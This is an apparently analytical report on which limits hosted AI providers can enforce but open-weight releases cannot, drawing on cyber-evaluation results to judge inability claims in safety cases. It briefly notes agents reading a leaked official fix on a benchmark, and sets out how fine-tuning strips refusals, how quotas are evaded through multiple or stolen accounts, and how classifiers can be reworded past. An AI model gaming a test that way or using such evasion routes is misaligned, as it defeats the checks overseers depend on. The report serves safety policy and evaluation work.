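# Limits that a hosted AI model can enforce and an open-weight release cannot, and what they mean for safety cases

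## Hosted models, downloadable weights and capability claims

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it writes. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Developers offer models in two main ways. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests through an app or an API (an interface through which one company's software calls another's). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

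Open-weight models are close to hosted models in ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for skill at cyberattacks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A model's capabilities depend partly on the reasoning time, repeated attempts, tools and further training its user gives it. A company that hosts its model can limit these, some more firmly than others, but once the weights are public, each user decides how much of them to use. Developers often defend a release by arguing that the model cannot do some dangerous thing. That claim may hold for the hosted model but not for the same weights after download.

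### One request through a hosted model

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to search her company's software for security holes. The provider can intervene at each of the six points her request passes through: account, quota, settings, model, tools and answer. It has much more control at some of these points than at others.

A user of a hosted model first needs an account. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for official business documents, a government photo ID or both before it gives access to certain models and features, and one individual can verify only one account or organization. Anthropic's requirements vary by model. Its *Migration guide* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as needing no approval, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved customers in a programme called Project Glasswing.

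Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets quotas for each customer organization on requests per minute, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per minute, and spending per month. The stated purposes are to mitigate misuse and manage capacity. The spending cap is $500 a month on the Start tier and $200,000 on the Scale tier, and the largest customers negotiate their own terms. For a long job, the monthly cap is a much tighter limit than the rate limit. Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, so $500 buys at most 10 million. At the Start tier's limit of 100,000 output tokens per minute, the programmer could use them all in 100 minutes. After that, the API rejects her requests until the next month begins or Anthropic raises her limit.

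The request also includes settings, of which reasoning effort matters most here. It governs how much the model reasons in one call before it answers. The customer picks a level, from low to max, but Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget"; a separate parameter puts a hard limit on the call's output. Anthropic decides which options customers have. On Claude Opus 5.5, for example, customers cannot switch reasoning off, and the API returns an error if they try. Anthropic could also withhold the top level, which it now offers on nearly all its current models.

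The request then goes to the model, whose weights are on hardware that the provider runs or rents. The provider decides which version of the model answers, and can replace or withdraw that version.

Providers have the least control over the tools a model uses. A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that when a model needs to run a command or query a database, it writes a structured request, a program carries out the request, and the result goes back into the conversation. For a few tools, such as web search and a sandbox for running code, that program runs on Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic can limit it or turn it off. For the vast majority of tool traffic, the program belongs to the customer. If a customer connects a vulnerability scanner, it runs on the customer's machine. Anthropic receives the customer's description of the tool and whatever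 results the customer chooses to send back, but never sees the tool's code.

The last control applies to the answer. Several Claude models run behind safety classifiers, programs that check an exchange for prohibited content. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how a classifier can decline a request before the model has written anything or cut the answer off partway, after which another Claude model may take over if the customer has set that up. One category is cyber harm, and Anthropic warns that benign security work can also trigger it, so the programmer may well encounter it. Anthropic varies the classifiers by model, as it does the account check. Fable 5.1, which needs no approval, runs classifiers, and Anthropic lists them among its differences from the restricted Mythos 5.1. Of the earlier pair, Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline requests and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's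 *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, does not.

Separately, the provider decides whether customers may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data or tasks.

### The same request on a downloaded copy

Suppose the programmer downloads an open-weight model and loads it onto a machine she owns or rents. She has no account with the developer, and only her hardware and budget limit how much she can use the model. She decides how long it reasons and how many attempts it makes. She can also connect any tools she likes and train the model further.

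A developer may publish a filter alongside the weights, but people who download the model don't have to run it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that such external safety tools are valuable to release but trivial for anyone with the model to disable. They add that nobody can monitor use centrally, because requests never pass through a central point. The weights do retain the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

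AISI's cyber tests show what a holder of weights can decide. On a set of 70 short tasks, the institute allowed each model five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On long simulated attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. It ran the open-weight models on services other than the developers' own. When one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some tasks, the testers asked again a few times. AISI also chose the budgets for the hosted models, but the developers of those models could have capped the runs or closed the account, which the developers of the open-weight models could not do.

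An intermediate case is a company that serves another developer's downloadable weights to paying customers. Such a host holds the controls that the developer gave up. For example, Doubleword's documentation, *Reasoning effort*, lists every level from none to max for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that another company built. Doubleword could remove the higher levels, but its customers could switch to another host or download the weights themselves. The restriction would therefore apply only to Doubleword's service and would not be evidence of what the model can do elsewhere.

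### Affordances and safeguards

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) groups reasoning time, quota, tools and the like under the term "available affordances", defined as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has at its disposal. The paper uses the term to distinguish several meanings of "capability". A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. For a model that has learned to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. A system's reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it is able to obtain from its current situation.

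An affordance limit restricts one of these resources, whereas a safeguard allows or blocks a request based on its purpose. Sharkey and colleagues do not make this distinction (they count guardrails and prompt filtering among the ways to constrain affordances), but it matters because the two fail differently. A customer who finds wording that gets past a classifier has beaten the safeguard but can still spend only $500 this month. A spending cap does not depend on judging intent, so it also allows any harmful request that fits within it.

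Fine-tuning does not fit neatly into this scheme. Sharkey and colleagues say that training changes a system's absolute capabilities, whereas extra affordances change only how much of those capabilities the system can use. That describes the mechanics fairly, but permission to train is also a resource that a provider can grant or withhold, like access to a tool. It therefore belongs on the list with the other resources in an account of who controls what.

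### What a capability claim says

The capability of model *m* under affordances *a*, written *c*(*m*, *a*), is the best result a determined user could get from *m* on a stated task, measured, for example, by the share of attempts that succeed. Here *a* is everything the user can give the model, and *m* is the weights as the developer released them. If *a* includes fine-tuning, *c*(*m*, *a*) also covers whatever the retrained versions can do.

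Because *c* is a best result, extra resources can never lower it: the user may leave them unused. If *a*′ contains everything in *a* and more, then

*c*(*m*, *a*′) ≥ *c*(*m*, *a*).

It also follows that a successful test sets a lower bound on *c*, but no test can set an upper bound. An evaluator who has tried some prompts and one scaffold (the software that runs the model's tools, manages its memory and calls it repeatedly) has found one way to use *a*, and a better one may exist. Searching for better ways is called elicitation. AISI says that its setup probably understates the open-weight models' capabilities slightly, since it did not tune anything for them. Sharkey and colleagues say more generally that behavioural tests can show that an ability is present but cannot conclusively show that it is absent.

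A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes this standard definition and traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) apply the method to AI. In their version, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe in a specific setting and period stays below a threshold such as 0.1%.

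The simplest claim to put in a safety case is one of inability, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, phrase as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how this might look for a widely deployed model, with a list of dangerous capabilities as red lines and evidence that the model crosses none of them. Clymer and colleagues, who treat inability as one of four kinds of argument, go further and require that the model be incapable in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power.

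Let *T* be the level of performance at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The full inability claim is that *c*(*m*, *a*) < *T* for every realistic *a*. A conditional inability claim is weaker because it asserts this only for the *a* inside a stated set *E*. This set, called the declared envelope, covers the affordances and compute under which the developer says the claim holds.

Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model such as GPT-4, which they suggest may be unable to add two six-digit numbers. If so, the claim "this model cannot add six-digit numbers" is true within an envelope that allows only text input and output. The claim becomes false if the model is given a web browser, because it can then use an online calculator, even though its weights haven't changed. If the developer had declared "no calculator" but allowed browsing, the model could still have reached a calculator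 through the browser. An envelope therefore has to cover what its affordances lead to, which is why reachable capabilities matter as well as contextual ones.

AISI's longest published test shows the same thing for a more dangerous capability. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. On average it kept pace with the hosted Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. "GLM-5.2 stalls early in this attack" is a fair claim about the model running in AISI's scaffold with 100 million tokens, but a much weaker one about the released weights. AISI estimates that such a run costs $46, so a run with ten times the token budget would cost roughly $460, and a holder of the weights could also train the model on similar networks first. The test doesn't measure how far the model would get under those conditions.

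### When a limit is enforceable

An envelope is an assumption about how people will use the model, and someone has to ensure that it holds. In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, the developer has to justify its assumptions about deployment before arguing about the model's behaviour. Examples include the assumptions that the weights are secure and that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. Goemans and colleagues likewise want a real safety case to specify whether customers reach the model through an API or can download it.

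A claim that relies on limits to a model's affordances is justified if those limits are enforceable. A limit is enforceable if the party making the claim can impose it on every user, see when someone breaks it, and restore it.

Many apparent limits do not restrict what users can do. A licence can forbid long runs on downloaded weights, but the developer cannot enforce the ban because it cannot see the runs. Default settings do not restrict users either. Claude Opus 5.5 reasons at medium effort by default, but any customer can select max, so a safety case that assumed medium effort would depend on customers' choices. Anthropic's monthly spending cap is an enforceable limit on organizations outside the negotiated tier, because Anthropic tracks their spending and the API stops serving them at the cap. Whether it also limits a person depends on how hard it is to open a second account, which identity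 checks like OpenAI's can make harder.

Whether a limit can support a safety case also depends on who is making the case. A third-party host can enforce a token cap on its own customers, but the developer of the weights cannot cite that cap in a safety case for the release. All of a provider's limits work only while no one else has the weights, because a thief who copies them is in the same position as someone who downloaded an open release.

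Four kinds of limit come up again and again in claims about capability. Control over them divides as follows.

| Limit | Hosted model | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (reasoning effort, tokens per task) | Provider sets the ceiling for each call; customer chooses below it and decides how many calls to spend on a task, within quota | Whoever runs the copy |
| Usage (accounts, rates, spending) | Provider | Whoever runs the copy |
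| Tools and scaffold | Provider for tools on its own servers; customer for the rest | Whoever runs the copy |
| Fine-tuning | Provider decides whether to offer it and on what terms | Whoever holds the weights |

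## Caps on reasoning effort and token budgets

How much compute a model uses on a task depends on four easily confused settings. Reasoning effort and the output limit apply to a single call, and the output limit caps how much text the model can write in that call, including its reasoning. The token budget covers everything the model reads and writes across all its calls on the task. The fourth setting is the number of separate attempts at the task. A provider can cap effort and output on its own servers, but the customer's software usually sets the token budget and the number of attempts, so the provider may still have little control over how much compute a customer uses on a task.

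### Per-call limits and per-task totals

A provider can enforce a ceiling on reasoning effort by restricting the levels a model accepts. The levels that OpenAI offers vary by model, and Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists high as the only one that gpt-5-pro supports. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* warns that requesting an unsupported level returns an error.

A cap on effort is hard to convert into a number of tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) lists the methods that developers have disclosed for controlling effort. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Moonshot AI penalized Kimi K3 during training when a run exceeded the token budget for its problem. The software that runs Qwen3 interrupts the model's reasoning when a budget runs out, and only this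 method stops the model at a known number of tokens. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) adds that omitting the effort setting has different effects on different models, even from the same provider. A declared limit of "medium effort" is therefore vague unless it names the model and gives a figure in tokens.

The output limit is separate from the effort setting, so a customer who asks for maximum effort but sets a low limit can get an answer that breaks off partway. Anthropic advises customers who run Claude Opus 4.7 at either of its top two effort levels to start with a limit of 64,000 tokens, so that the model has room to think and act.

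Neither limit prevents another call. An agent calls the model again after every tool result, and each time the customer's software sends the history so far. Suppose an agent makes *k* attempts at a task, with *n* calls in each. If call *j* of attempt *i* reads *x*ᵢⱼ tokens and writes *y*ᵢⱼ, the total is

*T* = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*x*ᵢⱼ + *y*ᵢⱼ).

An output limit *L* guarantees only that each *y*ᵢⱼ is at most *L*. The customer chooses *n* and *k*, so *T* has no upper bound. For coding agents, most of *T* is input, because the model processes the history again at every call. For example, an agent that starts with a history of 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 tokens per call uses more than a million tokens in ten calls, but only 20,000 of them are output.

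Models also have a context window, the most text they can take in at one call. Software can get around this limit by compaction, which means that when the history grows too long, the model summarizes the earlier part and the summary replaces it. If a provider tried to cap the tokens spent on each task, a customer could get around the cap in the same way by pasting a summary into a new conversation, and the provider would have no simple way to recognize it as the same task.

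Claude models accept a token budget for a whole task, but LangChain's *output config* describes it as advisory. According to OpenRouter, the model sees a countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to set priorities and finish in an orderly way. The customer sets this budget and can omit it. A provider that runs the loop itself, as in a chat app, can count the tokens for the whole task and stop it at any point. For API customers, the provider has to rely on the account's quota, which covers all of a customer's tasks together.

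### What a larger token budget adds

Most of the evidence on token budgets comes from AISI. The main experiment in its paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six hosted models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs at every task in the same simple scaffold. In each run, it could submit an answer, get a response and try again, up to 999 times. In five of the runs, the response confirmed only that the answer had been saved, while in the other five it showed whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, its score. The software compacted the history once it passed 130,000 tokens, and a second model ended any run that produced three equivalent answers in a row.

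The token budgets went well beyond what evaluators normally allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Average gain between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
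| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The differences between models behind these averages are large (the FrontierMath figure is 11.7 ± 11.0), and the FrontierMath set had only twelve problems. The two software benchmarks gain little because evaluators already allow generous budgets for them. Over the range from 1 to 10 million tokens, however, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports gains of about 25% on the software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, with Humanity's Last Exam stopping at 5 million. These percentages appear to be relative increases, since the FrontierMath gain over the same range is 11.7 points.

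In hacking tests, models kept improving at much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a joint study with the security company Irregular that allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on short tasks. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at the full budget cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, so Anthropic's $500 monthly cap for its Start tier would allow about fifty average runs a month.

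Longer attacks need larger token budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI saw no plateau, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get the improvement. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in the corporate network attack, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 later stalled. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records that newer models have finished this attack, Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

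AISI offers an explanation for this pattern. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, it compared how long the task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions, so a fixed budget rules out the longest tasks first. A provider that could enforce a budget per task could therefore limit long attacks, but providers cannot enforce one on API customers, for the reasons above.

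AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models on its hacking tasks, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For one other recent model, it rises from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. I would not rely on the 14-hour estimate, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more.

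Mythos Preview solved all six of those every time, even with 2.5 million tokens, so the estimate depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the data. The data support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

### Rising curves and flat ones

McFadyen and colleagues plot the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used *t* tokens. If run *i* first succeeds after κᵢ tokens, the curve is

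*S*(*t*) = the share of runs with κᵢ ≤ *t*.

A model's measured success rate can only rise or stay level as its token budget grows. If evaluators stop each run at 50 million tokens, a run that would have succeeded at 60 million counts as a failure, just like one that would never have succeeded. If runs are still succeeding shortly before the cutoff, more would very probably have succeeded after it, so the score at the cutoff is a lower bound on what the model can do. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

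McFadyen and colleagues measure a curve's slope over the last doubling of the budget and call the curve flat if a tenfold increase would add less than one percentage point. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models in the short hacking tasks at 50 million.

A tight limit can also distort comparisons between models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) re-examines a security benchmark that limits the number of messages and gives any run that reaches the limit a zero, even if it has already passed some checkpoints. Given enough turns to finish, the two best open-weight models matched or outscored the two strongest closed ones.

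These curves may overstate what users can achieve. AISI counts a run as successful if any of its submissions is correct, but a user without an answer key may not know which one to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Being told whether an answer is right also helps the model keep searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. These problems matter less for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

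Extra tokens help very little on some tasks. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. In security work, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the budget, but on BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation, runs that spent more did not necessarily do better. Often the agent had already missed the key evidence and spent the extra money on further searches.

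Even the HealthBench plateau applies only to spending tokens on one long run. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total among ten separate attempts and counted the best, average success rose from 50% to 78%, with success defined as an answer scoring above the median. A patient could not pick the best of ten answers as the graders did, but the result shows that a flat curve for one long run does not prove that more compute is useless.

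Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, makes a broader case for limits. The work came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. It asks whether developers could get around a legal limit on training compute by letting a smaller model reason for longer. Ruiloba Portilla grouped benchmark results by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best models in each group. Scores rose and then levelled off or fell, whichever half-year the models came from. A model with a tenth of the training compute could match a larger one on a set of science questions, but needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. (The post calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, though those two numbers give about 1.2.)

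This is weak evidence about what happens when someone raises the budget of a single model. The points on each curve mostly come from different models, so a fall at the right-hand end may only mean that some weak models reason at great length. Several of the benchmarks are also close to saturation. Diminishing returns are not really in dispute, since each extra token adds less than the one before even if every doubling of the budget adds the same number of points. A safety case depends on whether the curve goes flat at a budget that a determined user could afford. AISI has not found that point for its harder hacking tests, and Ruiloba Portilla finds that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time.

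### Changing the effort level alone

AISI's main experiment cannot show the effect of a cap on reasoning effort, because McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort (xhigh for Claude), with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. They varied conditions at the level of the whole run. Measuring the effect of an effort cap would require running the same model on the same tasks at several effort levels.

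Sun and colleagues did this with eight models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of them solved with reasoning off, at low effort and at the highest level tested (xhigh for the GPT models, max for the others). Inkling, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3 are open-weight.

| Model | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3 / 75.7 / 96.7 | 39.3 / 49.4 / 70.8 | 40.9 / 47.7 / 56.8 |
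| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3 / 96.7 / 99.7 | 66.3 / 76.4 / 82.0 | 43.2 / 59.1 / 59.1 |
| Inkling | 25.7 / 77.7 / 94.3 | 42.7 / 31.5 / 37.1 | 43.2 / 25.0 / 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0 / 96.3 / 95.3 | 65.2 / 56.2 / 69.7 | 56.8 / 54.5 / 72.7 |
| Kimi K3 | – / 65.7 / 90.7 | – / 77.5 / 73.0 | – / 54.5 / 70.5 |

The "corrected" version of SWE-Bench Pro removes a leak that let agents find the official fix in the project's history. In the original version, GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, so some of the apparent benefit of higher reasoning effort came from looking up the answer more often.

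Each mathematics problem gets a single call. Turning reasoning off lowers these models' scores by 30 to 71 points compared with their top setting. Capping reasoning effort at low would lower scores by at most 25 points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's score would not drop.

Results for agents are less consistent. Going from low to top effort changed scores by anywhere from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 29.5. The samples are also small, with one run on each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the error margins are roughly 10 and 14 points. The test rules may also have lowered scores at the higher effort levels. Terminal-Bench has time limits, and SWE-Bench Pro runs that cost more than $5 counted as failures even if their solutions worked. Someone without those restrictions might gain more from high effort than the table shows.

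Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, ran Kimi K3 on four agent benchmarks. Raising effort from low to high increased its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Raising it from high to max used another 0.80 million tokens with no measurable improvement, and 81% of those tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two coding agents, which used clearly more tokens at higher effort but performed better only on some metrics. These results suggest that customers would often lose little if a provider withheld only the top effort level.

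A cap on reasoning effort is a poor substitute for a cap on total tokens. Even a much lower effort cap may not save compute, because an agent that reasons less per call may make more calls. On tasks that it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much. Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.48 million fewer tokens at low effort than with reasoning off, and did slightly better. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more tasks at higher effort but used about the same number of tokens per solved task at every level.

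Higher effort does not improve results on every task. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. Some of this change is chance, since each task had one run per level. The differences between levels still matter for measuring *c*(*m*, *a*), the best result that a determined user could get, because that user can try several levels. An evaluator who tests only the top level may miss tasks that the model solves at a lower one.

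Sun and colleagues tried a simple version of this strategy that starts at the lowest reasoning level and retries at the highest if a check shows the first attempt failed. For Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench, it raised the success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut the cost by 30.5% compared with always using the highest level. Across all eight models and all benchmarks, it did at least as well as the highest level alone. The comparison somewhat favors the strategy on the agent benchmarks, where it gets a second attempt and an outside check that the single run lacks, but a real user who can check the result has the same advantages.

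A provider would also have to reset any effort ceiling for each new model. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. If a provider had judged Sonnet 4.5 safe at full effort and wanted to deploy nothing more capable, capping Opus 4.5 at medium effort would have met that goal on this benchmark with no margin.

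### When the user sets all four

Users of a downloaded model can raise its reasoning effort, and the method depends on how the developer built the setting. Users of gpt-oss write the highest level into the system prompt, while users of Qwen3 raise the token limit at which software cuts off the reasoning. Users can also mix levels within a run, with little reasoning for routine steps and a great deal for difficult ones.

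API customers already choose their token budget and number of attempts, within an account quota. For these two settings, an open-weight release removes only the quota. The user can then continue a run for as long as it makes progress and start another afterward, within the limits of money and hardware discussed in a later section.

Repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

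1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and fifty give 92%. A developer who reports a 5% success rate as evidence of inability is therefore relying on users to stop early. This calculation does not apply equally to every task, because a 5% average may include some tasks that the model solves often and others that it never solves, however many times it tries.

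When the total token budget is fixed, users have to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts outperformed one long attempt only when the total reached several million tokens, because each attempt needs substantial compute to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 219,000 tokens were enough. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse when it was split. A user who can raise the total can avoid this trade-off by making many long attempts.

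A model may stop before it uses up its token budget. In AISI's tests on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, right or wrong, and few ran out of tokens. Publishing the weights does not remove this limit, because it comes from the model and not the provider. But AISI observed it with only one simple scaffold, and a user who writes a better one may get more from the same weights.

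## Rate limits, customer accounts and withdrawal of access

A provider that cannot cap the tokens an API customer uses on one task can still cap the account's total usage per minute, day or month. These limits are easy to enforce on each account, but whether they restrain a person depends on how many accounts that person can get.

### How usage limits work

Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits on input and output tokens for each class of model. On the Start tier, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 2 million input tokens a minute and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. Input cached from an earlier call doesn't count toward the limit, so a customer whose input is 80% cached can send 10 million input tokens a minute. Agents benefit a lot from this rule because they resend their history with every call.

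OpenAI also counts requests and tokens per day, and both companies set monthly limits. A concurrency limit caps how much work a customer can have under way at once. Anthropic applies one to batch jobs, where a Start customer can have up to 200,000 requests in the queue. OpenAI may also reject traffic that grows too quickly, and advises customers who send more than 1 million input tokens a minute to add no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

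Most of these limits exist to share out computing capacity. OpenAI says it uses them to protect against abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt the service, which threatens OpenAI and its customers rather than the outside world. Anthropic starts some new customers on lower limits to prevent fraud and abuse. Neither company documents a limit based on the number of tokens a dangerous task would need.

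At current levels, the limits would hardly slow such a task. The models AISI tested needed at least 30 million tokens to finish its simulated attack on a corporate network. Even with nothing cached, a Start customer could send Opus 5.5 that much input in 15 minutes. The $500 monthly cap probably wouldn't stop the attack either, because it would cover about fifty of AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens. Limits also rise with payment. A customer who has paid OpenAI $1,000 in total qualifies for up to $200,000 of use a month.

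### The ceiling on one actor

A provider could instead set a quota with a dangerous task in mind. If someone controls *N* accounts, each with a quota of *q* tokens a day, and uses them for *D* days, the most they can spend is

*B* = *N* × *q* × *D*.

A task that needs *W* tokens is out of reach as long as *B* is less than *W*. Suppose, to invent an example, that *W* is 30 million and *q* is 5 million. One account then takes six days, and six accounts take one. The attacker doesn't have to divide the task into six parts. When one account runs out, they can paste the history, or a summary of it, into the next and carry on. (Rereading it uses some of the new quota, so the real times would be slightly longer.)

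A daily quota that renews indefinitely only delays the task. To prevent it, the provider has to keep *N* × *D* below *W*/*q*, which is 6 here. For example, the attacker fails if the provider closes a single account after five days, or five accounts after one day. Lowering *q* would give the provider more time, but 5 million tokens a day is already tight for ordinary work. The coding agent described earlier, which starts with a history of 100,000 tokens, would run out during its 37th call. To lower *D*, the provider has to detect the misuse within days.

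The remaining variable is *N*, the number of accounts an attacker controls, and the strength of the ceiling depends on the identity check that limits it. Halving the quota doubles the number of accounts an attacker needs, which is no obstacle if opening one takes only an email address and a card number. If the false details for each account cost $10, the six accounts needed to finish in a day cost $60, but a strict identity check that raised the price of a usable account to $2,000 would bring the total to $12,000.

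OpenAI checks customers' documents before giving them access, but Anthropic also checks some customers later. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can require identity verification when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. An attacker who shows no such signs may never face that check.

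Some attackers avoid identity checks by using other people's accounts. Anthropic reports that criminals it suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys from a victim's software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A stolen key comes with a real customer's identity and quota. Attackers can also buy access from resellers, who open accounts in bulk and sell to people who never deal with Anthropic, so even a perfect record of who opened an account may not identify the person using it. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

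### Access tiers for vetted users

Providers can also use a customer's identity to decide which model they get and how often it refuses. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which used automated identity checks to reduce refusals for security work and gave a few organizations more permissive models. In August, OpenAI moved to two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as it expanded its Daybreak security programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had faced frequent refusals from the leading models.

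OpenAI now grants access as follows:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
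| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while Red is for businesses and other organizations. OpenAI reviews each application, considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Customers can't get Blue or Red access by paying more, as they can with the ordinary quota tiers. They may not resell the access or build it into products for others, and API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from an approved internet address. This makes a stolen key much less useful, because the thief would also have to send requests from the victim's network.

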